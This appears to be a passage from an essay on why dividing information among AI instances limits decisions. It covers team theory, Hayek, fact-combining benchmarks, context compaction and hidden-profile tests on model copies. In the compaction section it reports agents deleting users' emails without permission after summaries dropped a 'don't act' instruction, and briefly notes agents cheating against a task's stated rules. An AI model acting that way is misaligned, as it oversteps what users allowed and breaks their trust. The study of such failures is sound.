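A small example shows what a common goal leaves unsolved. Two independent numbers come from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. One agent sees the first number and the other sees the second. Each must estimate the sum of the two numbers, and both want to minimize the team's loss, which is the total of their squared errors.

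| What each agent knows | Its best answer | Expected squared error per agent | Team's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Its own number | Its own number | 1 | 2 |
| Its own number, and the other's with added noise of variance 1 | Its own number plus half the noisy message | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both numbers | Their sum | 0 | 0 |

The variances of independent numbers add, so an agent that knows neither number faces a variance of 2. Knowing its own number reduces this to 1, and a noisy message from the other agent reduces it to 0.5, because half the variation in the message is noise. Without a full exchange, the team still incurs a loss, even though both agents are perfectly loyal and give the best answers possible with the information they have.

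Making the two agents identical copies of one model would not help. Each would know exactly how the other turns a number into an answer, but not which number the other had seen.

The third row of the table also depends on the agents giving the message the right weight. An agent that added all of it instead of half would have an expected squared error of 1, the same as if it had never received the message. Passing information on can therefore achieve nothing if the receiver misjudges its reliability, which is the weak point in the claim that a unified mind gives each fact the weight it deserves.

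In a team of n agents, each agent tries to match the sum of n such numbers. The team's loss is n² if the agents see none of the numbers and n(n−1) if each sees a different one. If each agent also hears the other agents' numbers with noise of variance 1, the loss falls to n(n−1)/2, and with full sharing it is zero. For 100 agents, these losses are 10,000, 9,900, 4,950 and 0. Seeing one number each removes half the loss in a team of two, but only 1% in a team of 100. As an organization divides its knowledge among more members, each member's own knowledge covers a smaller share of what that member needs.

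In a team of 100, it takes 9,900 messages for every member to hear directly from every other. A central agent can instead collect the 100 numbers, add them up and send back the total, which takes about 200 messages. Even if each agent received the total with noise of variance 1, the team would lose only 99, against 4,950 when members write to each other directly with the same noise. One total replaces 99 messages because every member needs the same sum, and the central agent knows this in advance. A single total would help much less if each member needed a different combination of the numbers. The people who shortened NASA's charts for the top tier of its launch review were in that harder position, since they did not know that a later decision would depend on cold weather.

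Members can also follow rules that allow for their ignorance. In Arrow's example, several managers each control the supply of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, and whatever a manager holds back is worth less in another use. If the managers knew all the supplies, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest supply. If each knows only their own, Arrow shows that the best rule is for each to contribute their supply up to the same fixed limit.

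Suppose two managers each hold a different resource, with a supply equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a unit held back is worth 0.25. Arrow's formula then caps each manager's contribution at 0.5. If one manager has 0.9 and contributes 0.5, but the other has only 0.2, then 0.3 is wasted even though both followed the best rule. On average the team earns 0.354, compared with 0.417 under full information and 0.25 with no joint production. Planning ahead therefore recovers more than half of the possible gain from cooperation, but the team still loses 15% of the best possible result because neither manager knows the other's supply. Arrow notes that information also takes resources, so a team should compare the gain from sharing everything with the resources needed to do so. An AI team that needed very few resources to communicate would come close to full sharing, but sharing would still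 use some.

*Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) explains that more information never makes a team with a common goal worse off. When goals differ, more information can do harm. For example, two people who might have insured each other against an unknown loss can no longer do so once both learn who will suffer it. This counts in favour of shared goals, but the result assumes that members make the best use of the information they receive. A reader with limited attention can miss an important page because someone has added a thousand others.

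Finding the best rules is itself hard in general. Radner proved that when the unknowns follow normal distributions and losses are squared errors, each member's best rule is a weighted sum of what it observes. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved the general problem to be NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. If they are right, a superhuman AI would face the same limit, although it might find very good approximate rules.

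### Hayek's objection to the single mind

The most famous argument against putting all decisions in one place concerns whole economies. In the 1930s and early 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct production efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the board could never have that information, because much of it is local, scattered, quick to change and often hard to put into words. For example, a shipper knows of a lorry about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper knows of surplus stock that could cover a shortage. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot had to make the decisions that depend on such facts.

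Hayek claimed that the data are never "given" to a single mind, and could not be. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether that still holds for AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They argue that AI weakens two obstacles to central control by making knowledge easier to move and easier to process. AI systems digitize old records, learn skills from transcripts of people at work and find patterns that no person could list. Walmart's headquarters can now learn from checkout data what a shopkeeper once knew about a customer's taste in ice cream.

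Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each running one asset such as a café. The number λ measures how many times more a manager's investment yields when headquarters coordinates the assets. The number α is the share of that investment's value that managers could realize alone, which gives them a reason to invest in a business they own. Headquarters can process only K of the N assets. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

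λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.1, a headquarters that can follow only ten of them meets the condition if coordination multiplies returns about elevenfold. One that can follow all 100 meets it with a gain of only about 10%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also win with smaller gains.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should own assets, and the managers' side of their model depends on how ownership rewards effort. Agents that already share a goal largely don't need such rewards, but they still face the capacity limit K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimated in 2025 that an AI model could consider between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, and look up more when it needed to. That is a tiny part of the files at a company like General Motors, so a single AI there would still have to choose what to look up.

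Much central control doesn't require very powerful AI. In the 1980s, a system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters told each shop when to mix dough, which kinds to bake and when to give away samples. This works for selling cookies because headquarters can take daily measurements of the things that matter. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machine learning does worse on the "long tail" of rare situations with little data, and that in medicine safety-critical errors matter most in those situations. They expect the gap to narrow as AI gets better at learning from a few examples. Until the gap narrows, the case for a central mind is weaker for preventing rare disasters than for running shops.

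### Acting before the others have heard

Hayek's local facts go out of date, and even a perfect reporting system takes time to deliver them. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Two points on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds one way, and a question and its answer take at least 200. Real cables are longer, and equipment adds further delay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that because of such delays, traders already place their programs next to the exchange and spacecraft on Mars must act on their own. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars.

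Distance forces a choice between acting at once and staying consistent. Suppose two instances of one model, in Madrid and Wellington, share a budget of £100, and each receives a request to spend £80 at the same moment. If each checks only its own copy of the accounts, both see £100 available and approve the payment, spending £160 in total. If they check with each other first, they avoid the error but wait at least 200 milliseconds. If the cable breaks, they must either wait for a repair or risk overspending. They could instead agree beforehand that each may spend £50, which prevents overspending without any waiting, but either would then refuse an £80 request even if it were the only one. These fixed shares work like Arrow's ceiling and cause the same kind of waste.

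Greater intelligence helps the two instances choose better shares, perhaps by predicting from past requests what each is likely to receive. But neither can know about a request that reached the other 50 milliseconds ago. Faster thinking makes the delay relatively longer. To an agent that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a 200-millisecond round trip would be as long as 200 seconds of human thought. Instances on opposite sides of the world therefore cannot be a unified mind for decisions faster than the round trip, whatever their goals or memory.

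Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers work on a common task, have dealt with these problems for decades. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that teams of language models face them too. The agents learn about one another only through messages, work at the same time and sometimes make mistakes. An agent may therefore act on outdated information or overwrite another agent's file. A central coordinator that assigns work and controls changes to shared files prevents many such conflicts, but it also creates a bottleneck, and its failure can stop the whole team. If the agents organize themselves, the team can work around a slow member, but in the worst case every agent has to exchange messages with every other.

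### Does a team always outdo one mind?

A team suffers all these losses, but it may still be more powerful than any of its members. Winning a war or reaching the Moon takes thousands of people, and 100 people are still more powerful than one even if together they achieve only ten times as much. Some people conclude that the same should hold for AIs, so the most powerful agents will always be teams, however intelligent a single AI becomes. These agents would then look like companies or governments and would suffer from management overhead, conflicts of interest and perhaps mutiny. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made the related claim that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, because they can do things that people cannot do on their own.

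A team whose members share a goal can always tell a newcomer to do nothing. Adding a newcomer therefore cannot make the team perform worse, provided that doing so uses no extra resources and the team organizes itself as well as possible. Neither condition is safe to assume. Mieczkowski and colleagues found in experiments that teams that organized themselves typically took longer than a single agent working alone.

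Copies also use computing power that could go into one stronger agent. If 100 copies achieve ten times as much as one, a single system with the same total computing power does better if that power makes it more than ten times as effective. Supporters of the team argument reply that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so an AI improving its successor could use 1% of its resources to run copies of itself with little loss. This is a good reason to expect AIs to use copies, but it does not show that the copies would always add more than a better single system.

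How well a task divides also matters. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the greatest possible gain in speed from s workers when a fraction p of the work can go on in parallel:

1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if 95% of the work can be done in parallel, 100 workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast. If only half can be done in parallel, the limit is twice as fast. The formula leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. A team has a clear advantage in running thousands of separate conversations, or in working at sites too far apart for one controller to react in time. On a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, one better mind may do better than a team.

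So "always" is too strong, though the most powerful systems will probably use many instances. Those instances would still face limited information and delays, but if they shared one goal, they would have no reason to mutiny.

### Which limits yield to greater ability

Some of these limits come from physics or mathematics, and others from the weaknesses of people and present machines. Summarizing is subject to both kinds. There are far more possible fifty-page records than two-page summaries, so many different records must share the same summary. If the right decision differs between two such records, nobody who reads only the summary can be sure of deciding correctly. A cleverer writer can choose better what to keep, and one who knows exactly what the reader must decide may lose nothing that matters, as with the centre that sends back a sum.

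| Limit | Does it hold at any level of intelligence? | What greater ability can change |
|---|---|---|
| Signals take time to travel | Yes | Nothing, and faster thinking makes the wait relatively longer |
| Distant instances cannot both act at once and be sure of agreeing | Yes | Better rules agreed in advance |
| Some steps must wait for others | Yes | Each step can take less time |
| A short summary cannot distinguish all the longer records behind it | Yes | Better guesses about what will matter |
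| Any one decision can draw on only a finite amount of information | Yes | The amount can grow greatly |
| Finding the best rules for a team can be NP-hard | Yes, for the hardest cases, if the usual conjecture is true | Better approximate rules |
| Nobody can use a fact that nobody has observed | Yes | More and better observation, and better inference |
| Skilled people cannot put all their knowledge into words | No | Machines can learn much of it from examples |
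| Messages change as people retell them | Mostly no | Exact copying removes most of it, but readers can still misunderstand |
| Decision-makers give evidence the wrong weight | Probably less and less | Better judgement, though some evidence will stay ambiguous |

Conflicting goals do not fit the table, because an AI could become far more capable while its copies still had different goals, and programs with modest abilities can share one goal perfectly.

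The limit on information per decision is the hardest to judge, because the world an AI has to understand may grow along with its capacity. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that machines may increase the number of situations a decision-maker has to consider. A superhuman AI could easily have read all of NASA's paperwork from 1986, but if it ran an organization of equally capable instances, each producing designs, plans and reports at machine speed, it might read no larger a share of their output than a human director reads of the files today.

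## Tests of single models: whether one mind uses everything it has been given

The theory of teams assumes that every member makes the best use of what they know. If a single mind always did this, knowledge could be siloed only between minds. Philosophers have found reasons to doubt that even careful, intelligent people always do. Experimenters have tested whether language models do by giving one model access to every fact it needs and checking its answers.

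### Beliefs that never meet

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, and since Lewis held all three himself, the inconsistency did not come from one person withholding information from another. He thought his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and that each situation brought some fragment into use but never the whole collection. Once he put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast to southwest.

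Philosophers call a mind fragmented when no single body of beliefs guides everything it does. The usual models of belief assume that one body of beliefs does, which is close to assuming a unified mind. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) gives an example that those models handle badly. During a thunderstorm the power fails and a man's television goes dark. He decides to check his email instead, walks upstairs, tries to switch on his computer, and slaps his forehead. He already knew that computers need electricity. Egan distinguishes ignorance from a failure to use what one knows. Sharing information can cure ignorance, but it would not help this man, because he already has the information.

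Whether a person can use a fact often depends on the question they are asked. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but cannot name her when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. They also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers have known "dreamt" since childhood but still have to search their memory for it. Elga and Rayo propose describing an agent with a table that lists what information it can use in each kind of situation. This requires no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so the table can describe a machine as well as a person.

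Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch. They had the records of the undamaged flights but did not think to use them.

Thinking can make a fragmented mind's beliefs more unified, and Rayo and Elga argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality often requires ordinary agents to follow trains of thought that do this. That takes time, and the agent has to choose which train of thought to follow.

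### Facts that a model has learned but does not join

A language model's weights store what it learned in training, but they have no index to search. In 2023 researchers reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not name A when asked who or what B was. This failure, known as the reversal curse, closely resembles Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name.

Other tests use two-hop questions, which need two facts in sequence. To say when the director of a certain film was born, a model has to identify the director and then find the director's date of birth. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes the research since 2023, when Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for cases in which a model answers both simple questions correctly but fails the combined one. Researchers who looked inside models found that the earlier layers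 often retrieved the director, but the later layers did not use the result.

Part of the difficulty is that a model computes each token, a word or part of a word, in one pass through its layers. If it must answer immediately, it has to do both steps in that pass. If it may write out its reasoning, it can write the director's name and then read that name like any other text while it looks for the date.

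Combining two facts is surprisingly hard for small models without written reasoning, even when both facts are in the text they are given. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by linking two of the others. Guessing would score 33.3%. In the main comparison, the only models that beat guessing were transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. They scored about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

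Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used artificial text to study how training affects this ability. They designed models that run through their layers twice and pass the intermediate answer, such as the director, to the second run as a token. When trained to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions answered almost every new two-hop question. When the models were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined. During the decline, they could still recall both facts but had lost some of their ability to take the second step.

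Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they provide little evidence about how well the largest models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Current systems also usually reason in writing before they answer, which largely solves the problem when the question shows which steps to take, as a question about a film's director does. Written reasoning helps less when nobody has asked the question that would connect two facts, and no system could write out its reasoning about every pair of facts it knows.

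### Facts in the context window

A model can read the facts in its context window instead of recalling them from training. Several current models have windows of up to one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) recounts a well-known early result called "Lost in the Middle", in which models found information near the beginning or end of a long text but often missed it in the middle.

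The best models are now much better at finding one fact in a long text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports tests that scored models on both their answers and the evidence they gave, using texts of up to a million characters (about 250,000 tokens). When the answer depended on one passage, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every length and GPT-5 scored 94% at the longest. When the answer required two passages, they scored 93% and 81% respectively at the longest length.

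Performance drops further when the answer depends on facts spread throughout the text. *Oolong* (2025) tests whether models can collect and combine such facts, and *CorpusQA* (2026) uses questions about whole collections of documents.

| Test | Model | Score on a shorter text | Score on a longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oolong* | GPT-5 | 85.6 (8,000 tokens) | 46.4 (128,000 tokens) |
| *Oolong* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 (8,000 tokens) | 25.1 (128,000 tokens) |
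| *Oolong* | Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 (8,000 tokens) | 62.4 (128,000 tokens) |
| *CorpusQA* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 (128,000 tokens) | 50.7 (1,000,000 tokens) |

The two Gemini models did about equally well on short texts in Oolong, but the newer one scored more than twice as high on the long ones, so greater ability does reduce this weakness. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports an average fall of 23.9 percentage points across 11 models as texts grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The fall was largest on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

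Tran and Saparov (2026) made the search itself difficult in *GraphNIAH*. They built each question from citations among real scientific papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The context listed papers and their references, mixed with irrelevant text. A model had to say whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another, choose the connected paper from a list, or count all the papers connected to a starting point. They included false trails as long as the true one, so a model could not just follow the only available path.

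Tran and Saparov tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. When the chain contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered the yes-or-no questions no better than chance, and mostly answered "no". Four of the eight models answered no counting questions correctly. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help. They suggest that the models often stop searching before they reach the answer. A wrong "no" is dangerous in practice because a reader cannot easily tell it from the "no" of a model that has checked everything.

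*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a similar decline with chains of logical deductions. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths of 14 and 16 and was close to chance at 22. All the texts were well within the models' context windows. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the basic tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

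A chain of 16 links is much longer than the reasoning that would have prevented most of the accidents described earlier, so the two-passage questions are a better guide to those cases. The strongest models answer most of these questions correctly. But in an organization that receives thousands of warnings, a model that fails to combine two related warnings 7% of the time would miss some of the connections.

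### Long sessions and the handover note

An agent that works for hours fills its context with its own notes, search results and program output. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that as this material accumulated, agents missed explicit requirements more often, and sometimes found the right value but later copied it wrongly. One agent received a list of 100 products, none of which qualified, mistook it for the full catalogue and concluded that no suitable product existed. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a long history. They failed mostly by losing track of the goal or repeating themselves. Newer models may do better, but engineers still plan for the decline, which they call context rot.

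Compaction deals with both context rot and the size of the window. It usually works as follows.

1. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens in its context. When they reach a set limit, often 90 to 95% of the window but sometimes much less, it pauses the work.
2. It asks a model, usually the same one, to summarize the work so far.
3. It removes the old record and places the summary in a fresh context, with the system's standing instructions.
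4. The agent continues from the summary. At the next compaction it summarizes that summary together with the new work.

*Slipstream* (2026) describes this sequence as a routine part of long tasks. It is similar to a night nurse writing a note for the day nurse and going home. If the note leaves out that a patient reacted badly to a drug, the day nurse may give the drug again. The day nurse can at least examine the patient, read the chart or telephone the night nurse. An agent can reread any files it saved, but it cannot question its earlier self. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states formally that information discarded by compaction no longer reaches the model in the rest of the session.

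Compaction can interrupt work at a bad moment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a summary made at a fixed interval erased four facts the agent had already verified, leaving it to guess. The paper proposes letting the model decide when to compact.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. On the research task, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues think the newer models coped well partly because they could reread their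 progress from files on disk.

The summaries kept rules about how to do the work less reliably. In the program-building task, the first message prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the researchers had explicitly asked for summaries that kept the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

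Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these constraints. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An unfinished program shows what the user wanted it to do, but usually not which files the user told the agent to leave alone.

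Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* that this can cause harm. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries had already described the task as deleting emails.

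In Wang and colleagues' larger test, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, far below the 81% kept in real coding sessions. But the test mostly used smaller models and put each constraint at the start of a record of about 100,000 tokens, often joined from unrelated conversations. The real sessions are better evidence of ordinary use, though a 19% loss would still worry a user who says "don't delete anything."

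### Why scattered facts rarely meet

If the 41 million documents in the General Motors inquiry averaged 250 tokens each, they would fill about 10,000 context windows of a million tokens.

Suppose two facts, filed at random in such an archive, together reveal a danger. A single model that reads the archive one window at a time will read both facts, but the chance that they appear in the same window is about one in 10,000.

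Summaries improve the odds. If the model summarizes each window and a summary keeps any given fact with probability 0.1, independently of the others, both facts survive with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. That is 100 times better than relying on chance, but the danger still goes unnoticed 99 times out of 100. Even good summaries lose facts if the model has to summarize repeatedly. With a 90% chance of survival each time, one fact gets through ten rounds about 35% of the time, and two get through about 12% of the time.

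In practice, writers do not choose facts for a summary at random, so a well-informed writer can do better than these odds. But some facts look unimportant alone and matter only in combination with others. For example, a sensible writer would probably leave out the temperature on a day when a shuttle's seals were undamaged.

The model could instead read every part of the archive alongside every other part. If it divided the archive into 20,000 sections, each half the size of its context window, and read every pair together, it would need about 200 million readings, compared with 10,000 to read the archive once. Finding dangers that depend on three scattered facts would take far more. Any practical system therefore needs some way to choose which facts to bring together.

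### What the proposed remedies fix

**Larger windows.** Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 to a million or more, and further growth would reduce the need for selection and compaction. A window ten times as large would raise the chance that the two facts end up in the same window from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. In the tests, current models with large windows find single facts in long texts very reliably and usually combine two. But a model may be unable to use the whole window well, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.2 to 50.7. The gains between Gemini generations suggest that this will improve, but if the archive grew as fast as the window, the chance of both facts being in the window would stay the same.

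**Retrieval and external memory.** A retrieval system searches the archive for passages that match a question and puts them into the context. If each search found the right passage nine times in ten, independently, both facts would be in the context together 81% of the time, compared with one time in 10,000. The size of the archive would also matter much less. *Facts as First Class Objects* suggests that search works better for structured facts with unique identifiers, such as a part number and its specification, than for passages about a general topic.

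Search still depends on someone asking the right question. A GM engineer who thought of stalling as an inconvenience had little reason to search the legal files for the 1976 ruling that contradicted this view. The query also has to resemble the missing document, and a dangerous connection between two facts may be new to everyone, in which case no document describes it.

Keeping a complete record is not enough if the agent makes little use of it. Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This never clearly beat the ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate program that extracts the user's constraints and attaches them to every summary. It kept more than 90% of the constraints, and the models then followed them in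 93 to 96% of tests. This method works because its designers knew in advance that constraints matter, so no one can write a similar extractor for ordinary facts that only later turn out to be important.

A recursive language model keeps the text outside its context window, as data in a programming environment. It writes code to search, sort or count the text, and can split the work by sending parts of the text to other instances of itself. Salle and colleagues report that this approach outperformed a GPT-5 agent that used compaction in tests where the researchers supplied the whole text at the start. The compaction agent scored 70.5 on a web-research test but only 0.1 on a version of Oolong in which the answer depended on almost every line.

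This remedy suits tasks that require a complete check. A short program can follow every citation in GraphNIAH's examples without stopping early, if the model has copied the citations correctly. It could also have compared temperature with seal damage on all 24 shuttle flights in an instant, but only if instructed to. A system could try thousands of comparisons without being asked, but some would look alarming by chance. The Challenger pattern had about a one in 300 probability of arising by chance, so among 1,000 irrelevant measurements about three would look as strong. A capable system could investigate all three, though it would still have to judge which mattered.

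**Learning during deployment.** Current models mostly keep the same weights while they work, and use new information only while it is in their context. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from context, reports that leading models neglect or misapply information they have just received. A model that updated its weights as it worked could keep what it learned after the context was gone, without depending on a summary or a search to recover it. Supporters of this approach can fairly point out that human experts work this way, noticing connections with cases they read about years earlier and would not have thought to look up.

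There is much less evidence for this remedy than for the other three. Studies of two-hop questions also give a reason for caution, because facts in a model's weights do not necessarily combine. Zhang and Chen's models lost the ability to join two facts that they could still recall. A model that learns during deployment might therefore store knowledge that is missing from its context and still fail to use it. Written reasoning could then connect the facts if something prompted the model to recall them together.

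Merging everything immediately could also do harm. Egan's *Seeing and believing* (2008) argues that the way some minds form beliefs would make them better off fragmented, even with unlimited processing power. Elga and Rayo explain that he has in mind agents whose senses are not perfectly reliable but produce beliefs at once. An AI that learned directly from every report it read would be in a similar position, and one false report could affect all its decisions before anything contradicted it. The system could limit the damage by keeping doubtful reports separate until it had checked them, but in the meantime it would have to make decisions without them, even the true ones.

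## Experiments that divide information among copies of a model

AI models allow a direct test of how much dividing information harms decisions. Researchers give one instance all the facts needed for a decision, divide the same facts among several copies, and compare the answers. Since the copies share weights and instructions, any gap in the results comes from dividing the facts and having to recombine them.

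### Hidden profiles in human groups

The design comes from social psychology. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus used what psychologists now call a hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone holds point to a wrong answer. Members can find the right answer only by combining facts that each of them holds alone.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use an example in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, with a mudslide across its walking trails. Each leader also knows one more thing:

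- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

North Hill is the only place the villagers can reach, although it looks like the worst choice on the common facts. The private facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. Each of these four facts reveals little alone, and a truck bringing supplies even sounds like good news. A leader who hasn't heard about the fire has little reason to mention the truck.

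The leaders could solve the problem by each reading out everything they know, but human groups often don't do this. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarize decades of research in which groups kept repeating facts that several members already had, so discussion strengthened their first preference. They cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, which combined the results of many studies. It found that groups spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone had than on facts only one member had, and that they reached the right answer significantly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

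Li and colleagues measured the effect in 96 people in groups of four, using the evacuation problem and two others. Participants chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned a dollar for a right answer and another if the whole group got it right. When the facts were divided among the group, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before the discussion and 38.5% after it. Among people who had all the facts from the start, 60.4% chose correctly. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between the two conditions, although everyone had a financial reason to cooperate. With only 24 groups, these figures are rough.

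### The same test with copies of one model

Li and colleagues then gave the three problems to groups of four instances of GPT-4.1. An instance that had all the facts chose correctly 73.3% of the time, more often than the people did. When the facts were divided among the instances, they chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion and 23.3% after it, less often than the people did.

They then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems. Three are their own, five come from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%, and groups with divided facts averaged 30.1% after discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, against 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell by 75 percentage points, and discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano at all. Models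 that did better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

The researchers kept a generated problem only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with one agent's share. This filter makes sharing necessary, as the test requires. As a result, the 50-point gap shows how badly copies handle such problems but gives little evidence of how often they arise in ordinary work.

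The groups may have gone wrong because the agents didn't mention the facts, or because they heard the facts but didn't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the problems.

| How the agents discussed the problem | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarized every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
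| Each gave one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then weighed the evidence and voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each stated everything it knew in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The copies failed mainly because they didn't mention the facts they had. Once the facts were shared, the copies combined them almost perfectly. Prompts encouraging openness helped less. On the three original problems, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their score to 46.7%, and telling them that others might know different things raised it to 36.7%.

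Part of the silence came from the instructions, which told each agent to keep its messages to one or two sentences. An agent with eight facts and room for two has to choose without knowing which ones the others lack. More discussion didn't fix this. GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups mostly did worse. Discussion raised scores by 35 points for groups of three and by less than one point for groups of seven, though the researchers had only five problems for each of the larger sizes.

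Appointing a dissenter, a common remedy in human committees, had mixed results. Telling one agent to argue against the others raised a GPT-4.1 group's score on the three problems from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered a Gemini 2.5 Flash group's score from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Gemini group's original 88.9% was far above the 17.3% the same model scored on the 18 problems, so results depend heavily on which problems the researchers choose.

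Babu and colleagues had more success with a separate program that runs the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The program then chooses whether to challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to explain its disagreement, or ask the agent that has spoken least for new evidence. Before choosing, it runs a trial of how the agents would respond to each option, and it keeps only one. A human chair could not do this, since people cannot forget a conversation and start it again. Across 12 models, the groups did better than with fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes better than agents that all had every fact. The trial conversations use more computing power. Still, the result suggests that dividing a small number of facts need not hurt a decision if something manages the exchange well.

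These results bear on the disagreement between Dai and Shah over whether loyal copies could just ask each other for what they needed. The copies in HiddenBench had no reason to lie and could have asked at any time, but most groups settled on an answer before asking. Shah was right that loyalty alone did not get the information shared, though Dai was right that sharing it was easy, since one round of full disclosure nearly removed the problem.

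### Copies that know their information is divided

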